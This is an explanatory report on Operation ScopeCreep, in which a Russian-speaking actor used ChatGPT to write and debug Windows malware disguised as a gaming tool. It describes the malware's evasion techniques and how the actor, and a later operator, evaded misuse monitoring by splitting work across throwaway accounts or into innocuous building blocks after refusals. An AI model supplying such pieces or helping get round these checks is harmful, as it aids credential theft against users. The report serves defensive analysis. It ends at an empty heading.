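# Operation ScopeCreep: a Russian-speaking actor's use of ChatGPT to build Windows malware

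## What was Operation ScopeCreep, and how do we know about it?

Operation ScopeCreep is OpenAI's name for a malware campaign that it disclosed in June 2025. A Russian-speaking threat actor (a person or group behind malicious activity) used ChatGPT to write and debug malicious software for Windows. The actor hid the malware in a fake copy of Crosshair X, a tool for video-game players, and placed the copy in a public code repository that imitated the real product. When someone downloaded and ran the fake copy, it fetched more malicious files meant to steal the passwords and login data stored in the victim's browser. OpenAI detected the activity, banned the accounts and worked with the hosting company to take down the repository. The campaign appeared to OpenAI to be at an early stage.

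Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from four pages of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a 46-page report on ten cases of misuse.

The malware was disguised as Crosshair X, a paid program that draws an aiming mark in the middle of the screen, on top of whatever game is running. The maker's listing on Steam, an online shop for PC games, describes the real program as the most popular overlay of its kind there, with over 40,000 reviews. Players who like such add-ons are used to running small programs from makers they know little about, which probably made the tool a good disguise. OpenAI does not discuss why the actor chose it or how people found the repository.

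A trojanized tool is a copy of a legitimate program with malware hidden in it. The part hidden in this one was a loader, a small program that runs first, then fetches and starts the rest of the malware. It fetches the rest from a command-and-control (C2) server, a server the attacker controls that sends files and instructions to infected computers and receives the data they steal. Malware has persistence if it can keep running after a restart.

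ScopeCreep's author used both DLL side-loading and a packer to hide the malware. Windows programs borrow much of their code from shared library files called DLLs. In DLL side-loading, an attacker gets a trusted program to load a malicious library in place of the one it expects. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, includes this technique under *Hijack Execution Flow*. A packer is software that compresses or scrambles a program to make it harder for analysts and antivirus scanners to examine.

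Operational security means the steps an actor takes to avoid being identified or linked to its activity. A refusal is when a model declines to answer a request it treats as harmful. Uplift is the difference a model makes to what someone can do, or how fast they can do it, compared with the tools they would otherwise have used. For a malware author, those tools include search engines, forums and other people's code.

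### The June 2025 report

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the company counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported. The June 2025 edition followed one published on 21 February. Its announcement, dated 5 June, describes the cases as the work of the three months since the previous report.

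OpenAI labelled only two of the ten cases as cyber operations. One was ScopeCreep, and the other covered several threat actors linked to China, who used ChatGPT for research, scripting and system administration. Six of the others were wholly or partly influence operations, in which people used ChatGPT to write political comments and posts for fake accounts. The remaining two were a scam that offered high pay for trivial online tasks and suspected North Korean schemes to win remote jobs with invented résumés.

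This mix shaped the early coverage. Bond's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), a story for the American broadcaster NPR about OpenAI's call with journalists, did not mention ScopeCreep. In the trade press, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), published four days after the report, led with the Russian-speaking actor and summarized the malware fairly fully, using only information from OpenAI. OpenAI also gave the case its own web page, *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), a shortened version of the same text with no new facts. The page is dated 1 June 2025, four days before the report that OpenAI says it comes from, so the day is probably a placeholder for the month.

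OpenAI says it named the operation for the trojanized crosshair tool and the actor's stealthy tactics. "Scope creep" is also a project management term for a project's slow, unplanned growth, which suits an actor who asked ChatGPT for one small feature after another, though OpenAI doesn't explain the pun. There is no sign that the actor or any antivirus firm used the name.

### What OpenAI says about the actor

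OpenAI says little about who was behind the accounts, which "appeared to be operated by" a Russian-speaking threat actor. It does not say whether this was one person or several. The actor knew Windows internals, the lower-level workings of the operating system that most programmers seldom need to deal with, and took some care over operational security, mainly by using a series of throwaway ChatGPT accounts.

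"Russian-speaking" describes only the actor's language. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and a Russian speaker inside Russia does not necessarily work for the government. OpenAI does not explain how it identified the language, but its web page refers to "Russian-language accounts", which suggests that the actor typed its requests in Russian.

There is good reason to read the phrase narrowly, because elsewhere in the June report OpenAI went further when it thought it had grounds. It wrote that the accounts behind a campaign of German-language political posts "appeared to originate from Russia", and that posts from the campaign's Telegram channel regularly appeared on a site belonging to a Moscow-linked network. It tied its other cyber case to China through infrastructure related to two known hacking groups, and noted that the users in another operation were mostly active during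 Chinese business hours. It made no such remark about ScopeCreep. The report's opening summary also lists where the cases probably came from: four from China, one from Cambodia, one from the Philippines, influence attempts potentially linked with Russia and Iran, and the job schemes. That list covers nine of the ten cases and omits only ScopeCreep.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation*, published later, in October 2025, describes another Russian-language operator who used ChatGPT to work on password-stealing malware. In that case, unlike ScopeCreep, OpenAI named an affiliation. It linked the operator to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted proof of their activities in a Telegram channel dedicated to those groups. OpenAI does not connect that operator with ScopeCreep. Ordinary crime would fit ScopeCreep well, since stolen browser logins sell easily and a gaming tool is an odd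 way to reach a government's usual targets, but that is a guess based on the choice of victims, and OpenAI does not make it.

Much of the coverage did not keep this distinction. The Hacker News distinguished "Russian-speaking" from "Chinese nation-state" in its text, but its full headline referred to Russian, Iranian and Chinese hacker groups. Paganini (2025), in *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops*, wrote of "Russian and Chinese hackers". ClearanceJobs, a site for people with US security clearances, called ScopeCreep "a Russian attributed campaign", and Çıtak (2025) listed it among "state-linked malicious operations". None of these writers offers evidence beyond OpenAI's report, which does not support the descriptions "Russian attributed" or "state-linked".

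### How far the malware spread

OpenAI said the malware was "likely active in the wild", meaning on computers other than its author's, and that some samples had appeared on VirusTotal. It "did not see evidence of any widespread interest or distribution", and said that quick reporting and the removal of the repository "may have" limited the harm.

The samples on VirusTotal are the firmest evidence here, but each shows only that somebody had a copy and uploaded it. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists check it. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service shares the results with the companies whose scanners it uses, and paying customers can search the stored files and study them. The uploader could have been a victim, a wary player who never ran the program, a security analyst, or the malware's author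 checking whether scanners would catch it. The number of uploads also doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person could upload several times and victims who suspected nothing would have no reason to upload anything.

So OpenAI's finding is an absence of evidence, and it is hard to tell how thoroughly the company looked or how much it could see. It has an excellent view of ChatGPT conversations but a poor view of strangers' infected computers, and it would have needed the code host's help to count downloads. For the influence operations in the same report, OpenAI published follower counts, views and likes, and rated most of them on a six-step scale of reach, but it gave no rating or figures for ScopeCreep.

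Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, said on the press call that the operations had mostly ended early, without reaching large audiences of real people. But as Bond reports it, he was talking about the operations in general and judging them by social-media engagement. Engagement is a poor measure of harm from malware, which can do serious damage even if it reaches only a few dozen people.

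### What is missing from the public record

OpenAI described the malware's behaviour in some detail. It left out most of what an outsider would need to check or extend the account:

- The number of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI speaks only of "a cluster". Because the actor spent each account on a single improvement to the code, a count would have given a rough idea of how much of the work went through ChatGPT.
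- The number of victims, or of downloads from the repository.
- The dates of the activity. The three-month window before the report tells us roughly when OpenAI stepped in, and nothing about when the actor started.
- The models involved. ChatGPT offered several in the spring of 2025, and they differed a good deal in how well they could program.
- Any refusals. In the October case OpenAI says that its models turned down direct requests for malicious content. On ScopeCreep it does not say whether ChatGPT ever declined.
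- File fingerprints, known as hashes: short strings computed from a file's contents that identify that exact file.
- The name of the code host. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Report Identifies Malicious Use of AI in Cloud-Based Cyber Threats* names GitHub, the best-known site of this kind, but cites nothing for it. OpenAI writes only of "the code hosting provider".

The file fingerprints, or hashes, matter most because finding the sample is difficult without one. A researcher who had a single hash could look for the sample on VirusTotal, see which scanners flagged it and analyze the program. OpenAI gives the name of one malicious file, but a standard component of the Python programming language has the same name, so the name does little to identify the malware. OpenAI may have shared better identifiers privately with other companies. It says that it shared "relevant indicators" with industry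 partners in the China-linked case, and for ScopeCreep it mentions close collaboration with partners without saying what they received.

No security company or outside researcher appears to have published an analysis of the malware under the name ScopeCreep. Antivirus firms choose their own names, so one may well have described the same program under a different one, and nobody outside could tell. OpenAI does not seem to have returned to the case. The February 2026 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* lists no follow-up among its case studies.

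That leaves OpenAI as the only source, and it has an interest in how the story is told. It sells the product that the actor misused, and catching a malware author early is good for its reputation. It also opens the June report by recalling its own recommendations to the White House on AI policy. This doesn't make the account false, and some parts deserve more trust than others. The admission that ChatGPT helped somebody build working malware reflects badly on OpenAI, and the technical description is specific enough that anyone with a sample could contradict it. The claims that OpenAI caught the actor early and that the takedown helped are more flattering, and they are also the vaguest. Outsiders can't check what the actor asked and what ChatGPT answered, because only those two parties have seen the conversations, and OpenAI paraphrases a handful of them without printing any.

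Press coverage adds no second source and contains some errors. Campus Technology calls the malware "sophisticated", while OpenAI describes its capabilities as "not particularly novel". It also says that the actor controlled the malware through Telegram, but OpenAI mentions Telegram only as a way of alerting the actor to new victims. Kurko (2025), in *New OpenAI Report*, credits OpenAI with concluding that AI has lowered the technical barrier for attackers, and ends with quotations attributed to the June report. The June report contains neither that conclusion nor those quotations.

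OpenAI can report only on people who use its own service and whom it catches. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), called such reports a "brief" window because he expected threat actors to be running models on their own machines within a year, where no company could see them. That spring, OpenAI had already seen the China-linked actors working on setting up local copies of language models such as DeepSeek, among other tasks.

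## What did the malware do, and which parts did ChatGPT help with?

ScopeCreep was a fairly ordinary password stealer with a good disguise. Its author wrote it mainly in the programming language Go and built it to work in stages, so the file a victim downloaded did little harm by itself. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists what the malware could do and, separately, some of what the actor asked ChatGPT, and the two lists only partly overlap.

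### From the download to the stolen passwords

Public code repositories are good places to hide malware like the fake Crosshair X, because people trust the sites that host them and often go there for free tools. A careful player could still have been suspicious, since the real program isn't free.

The fake copy held only the loader, and the rest of the malware came from the actor's server. Malware authors have long split their programs this way because the first file contains little that looks dangerous, and they can change the later parts without touching the repository. ScopeCreep's author also encoded the later files and padded them with random bytes, which defeats scanners that look only for signatures, the fixed patterns of bytes found in known malware. But padding does not hide what the malware does, and a program that draws an aiming mark has no obvious reason to download other programs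 from an unknown server and run them.

The malware then tried to restart itself with administrator rights, which allow a program to change settings for the whole computer. Windows normally asks the user to approve this. OpenAI doesn't mention the malware bypassing the prompt, so the actor may have relied on victims to click "yes", as people do for many harmless installers.

With those rights, the malware could exclude itself from scans by Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Defender allows exclusions because administrators and programmers need them when scanning slows down legitimate software or wrongly flags it, but attackers have abused the feature for years. A new exclusion leaves a trace, so a security team can set an alert for one that appears just after an unfamiliar download. The malware also hid its command windows and paused between actions. Pauses can help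 it outlast automated analysis systems, which often monitor a suspicious program for only a few minutes.

ScopeCreep used DLL side-loading to hide its main code. It started a genuine copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs software written in Python, and the interpreter loaded a malicious library in place of its own. Anyone looking at the list of running programs would have seen only Python. MITRE ATT&CK lists about 120 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have used side-loading or a closely related technique, from state-backed spies to common password stealers such as Lumma and Vidar. MITRE advises defenders to watch for trusted programs that load libraries from unusual folders. A Python interpreter that suddenly appears on the computer of someone who doesn't write software is also a clue.

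OpenAI says the malware had "stealthy persistence" but doesn't explain how the persistence worked. It may have relied partly on side-loading, which runs the actor's code whenever Python starts, but something would still have to start Python after a reboot.

The author also wrapped the malware in Themida, a commercial packer that software companies use to protect their products from copying. An antivirus scanner can't block every file packed with Themida without also blocking legitimate programs. But a packed file is odd in a public code repository, where visitors expect to be able to read the code.

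ScopeCreep sent encrypted web traffic to its C2 server through a port, or numbered channel, that normally carries unencrypted web traffic. MITRE's *Non-Standard Port* (2020), another entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, says that attackers use such mismatches to get past filters or confuse analysts. The mismatch can also expose the malware, because a network monitor can tell that traffic is encrypted without being able to read it, and encrypted traffic is unusual on that port.

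Two other features made the traffic unusual. The malware didn't check the server's certificate, the digital document used to prove a server's identity, possibly because the actor had made the certificate without an outside authority. For each request, it also sent a randomly chosen label identifying the browser to the server. This gets past a filter that blocks one known label, but a computer that seems to switch browsers with every request is itself suspicious.

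The purpose of all this was to steal the passwords, login tokens and cookies stored in the victim's browser. A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. A thief who copies one can often get into the account without the password or the second code that many sites ask for. Criminals have stolen browser data this way for years, and security software can watch for it by flagging any program other than the browser that opens the browser's password store.

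The malware also sent an alert to the actor's channel on Telegram, a messaging service, whenever it infected a new computer. In OpenAI's summary of the sequence, this alert comes before the theft. Telegram is free and saves an attacker from building a notification system. The Russian-language operator in OpenAI's October 2025 report also used ChatGPT to write code that sent stolen data through Telegram. Connections to Telegram are unremarkable on many computers, but they look more suspicious when they come from a Python process that the owner never installed.

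Finally, the malware used proxies, which are relays that make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. According to OpenAI, they hid the real source addresses and imitated the victim's location. Imitating the location would be most useful after the theft, because many websites challenge logins from unexpected countries, and a proxy near the victim avoids that. Websites can check logins against lists of known proxy addresses, but these lists are never complete.

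### Other fake repositories

The lure needed only a plausible project page and a download link, which a criminal can make without a language model. Other criminals have made such lures on a much larger scale than ScopeCreep, which had one known repository.

Check Point Research's *Gaming Engines* (2024) describes GodLoader, a loader built with the free game engine Godot. The Stargazers Ghost Network, a group of GitHub accounts that spreads other people's malware as a service, distributed GodLoader through about 200 repositories in September and October 2024. More than 225 accounts gave those repositories stars, GitHub's version of a "like", to make them look trustworthy. The repositories mainly targeted programmers and gamers. Check Point says GodLoader infected over 17,000 machines, but it counted downloads of one malicious file, so the figure is better read as a number of possible victims.

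GodLoader's methods were much like ScopeCreep's. It requested administrator rights, set the antivirus to ignore the computer's whole main drive, and downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner and a password stealer. Its development was also similar. The earliest version, from June 2024, was nearly complete, and over the next ten weeks its author added a few features at a time, including checks for analysts' test machines and, in the last version, encryption. In early October, none of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the download.

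The BoryptGrab campaign, made public in 2026, resembles ScopeCreep even more closely. Trend Micro's *New BoryptGrab Stealer Targets Windows Users via Deceptive GitHub Pages* traces it to more than a hundred repositories that offered game cheats, voice changers, video editors and other tools. Their creators filled some description pages with search terms, and one fake page for the voice changer Voicemod appeared in Google just below the real result. Together, the campaign's components used DLL side-loading, a downloader written in Go, antivirus exclusions, theft from nine browsers and a proxy on the victim's computer. The author reused code already public on GitHub for the browser theft.

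Neither company mentions AI, but the attackers may still have used it, especially in the BoryptGrab case, since coding assistants were widely used by then. Researchers can rarely tell from the finished malware alone who or what helped write it. Even so, the ingredients were already in circulation, and GodLoader's author ran a larger campaign a year before ScopeCreep.

### What the actor asked ChatGPT

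The known requests are those described in a few paragraphs and a six-row table in OpenAI's report. Two of the rows describe the same request for help with antivirus exclusions, in slightly different words. The judgments in the last column of the table below are based on OpenAI's short description of each request.

| Request to ChatGPT | Purpose in the operation | OpenAI's category | How it looks by itself |
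|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault in an encrypted web request written in Go | Probably the malware's contact with its server | None given | Ordinary software work |
| Fix certificate errors | Encrypted connections to the C2 server | LLM Aided Development | Ordinary software work |
| Move the C2 server to production software | A sturdier server | LLM Aided Development | Ordinary software work |
| Build a library that runs the actor's code whenever Python starts | DLL side-loading | LLM Aided Development | Malicious on its face |
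| Add antivirus exclusions from within a program | Keeping Windows Defender away from the malware | LLM-Enhanced Anomaly Detection Evasion | Malicious on its face |
| Connect the code to Telegram and fix errors in the alerts | News of each new victim | LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity | Ordinary, unless the request mentioned victims |
| Explain crashes, using pasted crash reports and code | Repairing the malware | None given | Ordinary, unless the code gave its purpose away |

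Most of this is everyday programming. Honest developers often have trouble with encrypted connections, and the first two requests may concern the two ends of the same faulty connection. Programmers also routinely start with a simple test server that can handle only a few visitors, then move to production software before launch. The actor's request for help with this step suggests that they were preparing for real victims, but someone about to open a small web shop would ask ChatGPT the same question.

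The two requests marked as malicious are harder to explain as legitimate work. A programmer might replace a Python library for testing, and an administrator might exclude their company's own software from scanning on hundreds of machines, but neither usually wants a downloaded program to make these changes quietly on someone else's computer. ChatGPT's ability to distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones depends on how much the actor revealed. Each account had only one conversation, so ChatGPT had no earlier work to compare a request with.

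OpenAI's October 2025 report used the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. A Russian-language operator in that report made such requests, perhaps deliberately. When ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious software, the operator asked for separate building blocks and probably assembled them elsewhere. ScopeCreep's developer also worked piece by piece, but there is no evidence that a refusal was the reason.

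The crash reports came with the actor's own code, so OpenAI could see the actor's tools and live servers.

### Where the "LLM ATT&CK" categories come from

The category names in OpenAI's table began as a proposal from Microsoft, although they look like part of the official ATT&CK catalogue, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, published on 14 February 2024, listed nine "LLM-themed" techniques in an appendix. The company said it was working with MITRE to add them to ATT&CK or to ATLAS, a sister catalogue about attacks on AI systems.

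The nine categories were a first attempt to sort what Microsoft and OpenAI had seen state-linked hackers do with language models. On the same day, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described five such groups, which used its services for tasks such as translation, research and finding errors in code. It didn't list the categories and referred readers to Microsoft for the technical details. In October, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) sorted requests into Microsoft's categories in tables headed "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which makes the proposal sound more official than it was.

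Two of the three categories in the ScopeCreep table come from Microsoft's appendix. "LLM-aided development" covers the use of a model in developing any tool or program, malicious or not, so it includes work on both a certificate error and a side-loaded library. "Anomaly detection evasion" covers methods that help malicious activity blend in with normal behaviour. Switching off part of an antivirus program doesn't quite fit that definition, but Microsoft had already used the label for an Iranian group that wanted to learn how to disable antivirus software.

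Microsoft's nine categories don't include "post-compromise activity". OpenAI's October 2024 report uses the label for an Iranian group that asked how to extract passwords from computers. Microsoft's article had described two Chinese groups using a similar idea, "operational command techniques", but left it out of the appendix, so OpenAI may have been filling a gap. The label fits ScopeCreep less well, because the actor was fixing code meant to run after a computer had been infected and could have done so before infecting anyone.

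These categories describe what a request was about, not how harmful it was or how much the answer helped, so a long list of them can make a few debugging questions look like a broad attack.

MITRE has since added an ATT&CK entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), about attackers who ask chatbots for information on possible targets. One of its examples, the North Korean group Kimsuky looking for think tanks and experts, matches a case in Microsoft's 2024 article. The entry doesn't cover writing malware, so it wouldn't apply to any of ScopeCreep's known requests.

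Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a similarly named tool, the "LLM ATT&CK Navigator", which uses MITRE's official techniques instead of Microsoft's list. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used it to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malware, and about 55% to weaken or avoid security software. ScopeCreep's author used ChatGPT in similar ways. The percentages don't describe all misuse of Claude, however, because the researchers chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify.

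### Features with no matching request

The actor is known to have asked ChatGPT for help with the malicious Python library, the antivirus exclusions, the Telegram alerts and some of the work on encrypted connections. The known requests also covered the C2 server, which ran on the actor's side.

No known request to ChatGPT concerns the packer, the administrator rights, the padding of the downloaded files, the proxies, or the theft of passwords and cookies. The gap matters most for the theft, because that was the purpose of the operation.

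This has several possible explanations. The actor may have had the theft code already or copied it from a public source, as BoryptGrab's author did. Themida is a finished product, so using it takes little programming. ChatGPT may have refused to help with some features. Or it may have helped with all of them, and OpenAI published only a selection. On its web page about the case, OpenAI calls its list "representative examples".

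OpenAI has reported help with password theft elsewhere: its October 2025 table includes scripts for extracting passwords and cookies from browsers. The lack of any such entry in the ScopeCreep list makes it somewhat more likely that those conversations contained nothing similar, but the list is so short that this is weak evidence.

OpenAI's original report says that the actor kept asking ChatGPT to implement further features, and continues, "As a result, ScopeCreep showcased a range of techniques". It then lists all of the malware's capabilities, including the packer and the theft. Read literally, the passage attributes everything on the list to the actor's work with ChatGPT, which is more than the published requests support.

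The shorter web version keeps the two statements side by side but drops the words "As a result", so the second is no longer presented as following from the first. This wording fits the evidence better. The change may be a quiet correction or just a side effect of shortening, since the web page also omits the crash reports, the request for help in connecting to Telegram and most of the technical detail. Both versions say that the actor asked ChatGPT to implement new features, so the requests went beyond fixing errors in code the actor had already written.

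## How was the operation detected and stopped?

The actor behind ScopeCreep kept the requests to ChatGPT separate by signing up with a temporary email address, holding one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoning the account and opening another. OpenAI called this a "notable approach to operational security" and has disclosed almost nothing about how it found the accounts.

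### One account for each improvement

Temporary email services create a working mailbox on request and soon delete it. Many people use them to avoid spam, so having a temporary address proves little, but it also doesn't link the account to anything else its owner does. In a China-linked case from October 2025, OpenAI noted that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. Investigators can rarely make that kind of connection from a temporary address.

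Splitting up the work probably did more to hide the operation. Someone reading a single conversation would usually have seen a programmer fixing a faulty connection or upgrading a server, and would have had to read all of them together to see that one person was building a password stealer. Neither ChatGPT nor a filter that checks one chat at a time could compare the conversations. Detection therefore depends on working out that one person is behind a set of accounts with different addresses and no shared history.

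Linking accounts is harder than judging a single request, and a mistake can cut off an innocent customer. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" to stop abuse without disrupting everyday users. The same report describes a group of Korean-language accounts that also divided their work. Each account seemed to have one purpose, such as setting up a private network on a Windows server or converting a browser extension for Apple's app store.

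Switching accounts presumably made more work for ScopeCreep's author too, since a new account has no record of earlier chats and the actor would have had to explain the problem and supply the relevant code again each time.

### Detection and takedown

OpenAI credits a "scaled cyber abuse detection process" with finding the operation, but doesn't describe the process or say what first drew its attention. Nor does it say how many conversations the actor had finished by then. OpenAI has good reason to withhold a full description, which would help the next actor avoid detection. But without more detail, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI catches most people who work this way or was lucky with this one.

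OpenAI mentions no tip for ScopeCreep, although some of its other investigations began with one. Meta, for example, supplied the lead for one of the influence operations in the June report. OpenAI does say that "quick reporting" may have limited the harm from ScopeCreep, which could mean a report from an outsider or OpenAI's own report to the code host. The second seems more likely because OpenAI credits its own process with the detection.

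OpenAI banned all the ChatGPT accounts that it associated with the activity and worked with the code host to take down the repository. The takedown probably mattered more, because it closed the only known route to new victims. The actor had already abandoned most of the accounts, and the bans had no effect on copies that people had already downloaded, since the malware didn't need ChatGPT to run. But the takedown could not clean a computer that had already run the loader, and nothing prevented the actor from uploading the same files under another name. The distributors of GodLoader, for example, had used about 200 repositories.

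OpenAI doesn't say what happened to the C2 server or the Telegram channel. It had seen the server in use, so it may have alerted the hosting company, but there is no public record of that.

### What the crash reports gave away

OpenAI calls the case a paradox because the actor used ChatGPT to speed up the work, but this gave OpenAI the chance to find and disrupt the operation "in what looked like its early stages".

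The actor pasted crash reports and code that contacts a server into ChatGPT, which OpenAI says gave the company a "unique insight" into the actor's tools and live C2 infrastructure. This kind of crash report, called a stack trace, lists the functions a program was running when it failed, often with the names of files on the developer's computer. Code that contacts a server usually contains the server's address or shows where the program looks it up. An antivirus company would normally have to recover such details from the finished malware, and in this case it would first have to get past the packer.

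Two other cases in the June report followed the same pattern. OpenAI said the people behind the suspected North Korean job schemes had increased their exposure by using AI at every step. In an influence operation that probably came from China, users had ChatGPT draft what looked like an internal performance review, with timelines and a description of how they ran the operation. OpenAI could compare this document with the accounts' activity on social media.

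There is good evidence that a malware author who debugs with ChatGPT can reveal a great deal to OpenAI. As an argument against malware authors using chatbots, this holds only for those who use a monitored service and get caught. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many escape notice, and it would have trouble making one.

OpenAI says it acted quickly but gives no dates, so the timing is also hard to check. "Early stages" describes the malware's spread better than the software itself, which already had a disguise, a way to steal passwords and an alert for each new victim. The request for a sturdier C2 server also suggests the project was well advanced.

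### The October 2025 case

By contrast, the Russian-language operator whom OpenAI exposed four months later used a small number of ChatGPT accounts and returned to the same code across several conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. The requests also covered a wider range of malware, including parts of a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker control someone else's computer, and tools for stealing cryptocurrency.

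When ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, the operator asked for building blocks instead. According to OpenAI, the refused requests included some for exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types).

Refusals like these are useful, but they change what the company has to look for, because once a model has turned down the openly malicious requests, the rest look more like ordinary programming. The October operator's remaining requests were hard to judge one at a time, and ScopeCreep's author got a similar result by using a new account for each task, so in both cases the company had to look beyond individual requests.

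OpenAI reports no refusals in the ScopeCreep case, even to requests for the malicious Python library and the antivirus exclusions. A refusal would show that the model had detected the danger on its own, before investigators looked at the accounts.

The two cases also ended differently. In the October case, OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical indicators with industry partners, but said it could not verify anything the operator did outside ChatGPT. In the ScopeCreep case, it had found a public repository outside ChatGPT that could be removed. No published evidence links the two actors, and the methods they share, such as sending data through Telegram, are common among criminals.

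### After a ban

Banning the accounts may have changed very little by itself, because ScopeCreep's author already opened new ones routinely. OpenAI doesn't say whether the actor came back.

Other banned actors have tried to return to ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the accounts behind a political commenting campaign run by a marketing company in the Philippines, and believed that the same people then tried several times to come back. It also disrupted a probably Iranian operation in August 2024, but that operation was using ChatGPT again by the time of the June 2025 report and seemed to be taking more care to keep its different lines of work separate. Both were influence operations rather than malware projects, but a ban works the same way against either.

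A banned user can also switch to another company's service. One influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 involved an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection by reading Anthropic's report. Publishing these cases can therefore help companies follow an actor from one service to the next, but only if the second company also catches the actor.

### OpenAI's rules in 2026

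OpenAI has since tied access to its most powerful hacking-related tools to the user's identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a trial in which security professionals could apply for models that refuse less of their work. OpenAI kept automated monitoring in place, and even approved users may not create or deploy malware. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who is asking.

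OpenAI normally screens cybersecurity requests, which sometimes blocks legitimate defensive work. A later programme, Daybreak, has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the Blue level removes those checks for approved defenders, and the Red level gives access to models trained specifically for security research. The newest of these models, which OpenAI announced in November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is also available through Daybreak.

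The changes to ordinary accounts are more directly relevant to ScopeCreep. In September 2026, before releasing a model called Astra, OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Path to Astra* (2026). They were better at using context from more than one conversation, and OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it judged to be higher risk. The ScopeCreep actor held only one conversation per account, which makes such context hard to gather, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the new safeguards can connect conversations held on different accounts.

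OpenAI also found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that use tricks to seek forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, most of ScopeCreep's known requests did not need such tricks.

### Models outside any company's control

None of these measures works against someone who runs a model privately. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others can download, change and run it. If someone writing malware pastes a crash report into such a model on their own machine, neither OpenAI nor the model's developer sees the conversation.

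Threat actors were already interested in local models in 2025, when the China-linked users worked on local copies of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. According to OpenAI, one of those users also looked into having ChatGPT or DeepSeek read the results of a network scan and suggest what to try next. OpenAI knows about these plans only because the users discussed them with ChatGPT.

Downloadable models have improved a lot since then. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open models with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. By that measure, K3.1 Pro is far ahead of anything ChatGPT offered in the spring of 2025.

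K3.1 Pro is far too large to run at home on a single consumer graphics card. Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home. A lone criminal would need to rent or buy more powerful hardware, or settle for a smaller and weaker model. Using K3.1 Pro through somebody else's service is easier, but then a company may again be able to see the requests.

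Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't do what OpenAI did to ScopeCreep's author. The developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, according to Baptista (2026), *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Safeguards built into the model may not help much either. When British and American government testers tried Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3 was much weaker at both than the best American models.

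Moonshot tried to limit the danger before release by removing material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, less than the 90.5% solved by a version without the cuts but far more than the 33.3% solved by Kimi K3, the model it replaced.

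ScopeCreep relied on people choosing to run a fake program, not on finding and exploiting flaws. Its author mostly needed help with ordinary code, and Moonshot deliberately kept K3.1 Pro's general coding skills. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well models carry out programming tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%.

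## How much did ChatGPT help the malware's author?

ChatGPT probably saved ScopeCreep's author some time, but nobody has measured how much, and there is no sign that it gave the author an ability they couldn't have got elsewhere. OpenAI says only that the actor used its models "in an attempt to speed up" the work, and doesn't say whether the attempt succeeded.

### New capability, speed and access

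A language model can help someone write malware that does something earlier malware couldn't, finish ordinary malware sooner, or make malware they would otherwise lack the skills to make.

OpenAI judged ScopeCreep's features "not particularly novel", but ChatGPT could still have helped the author finish the malware sooner. A password stealer that is ready in March instead of June can be used against victims for three more months, even if its methods are old. Working faster also helps after release, because antivirus companies learn to recognize each version and the author has to keep changing it.

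ChatGPT probably helped the malware's author mainly by saving time. The author knew Windows internals, so they were not a beginner. Several of the known requests concerned encrypted connections and the C2 server, which require different knowledge, and ChatGPT may have made up for skills the author lacked in those areas. Without it, though, the author could still have read the documentation, asked on a forum or paid a freelancer.

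### A hypothetical calculation

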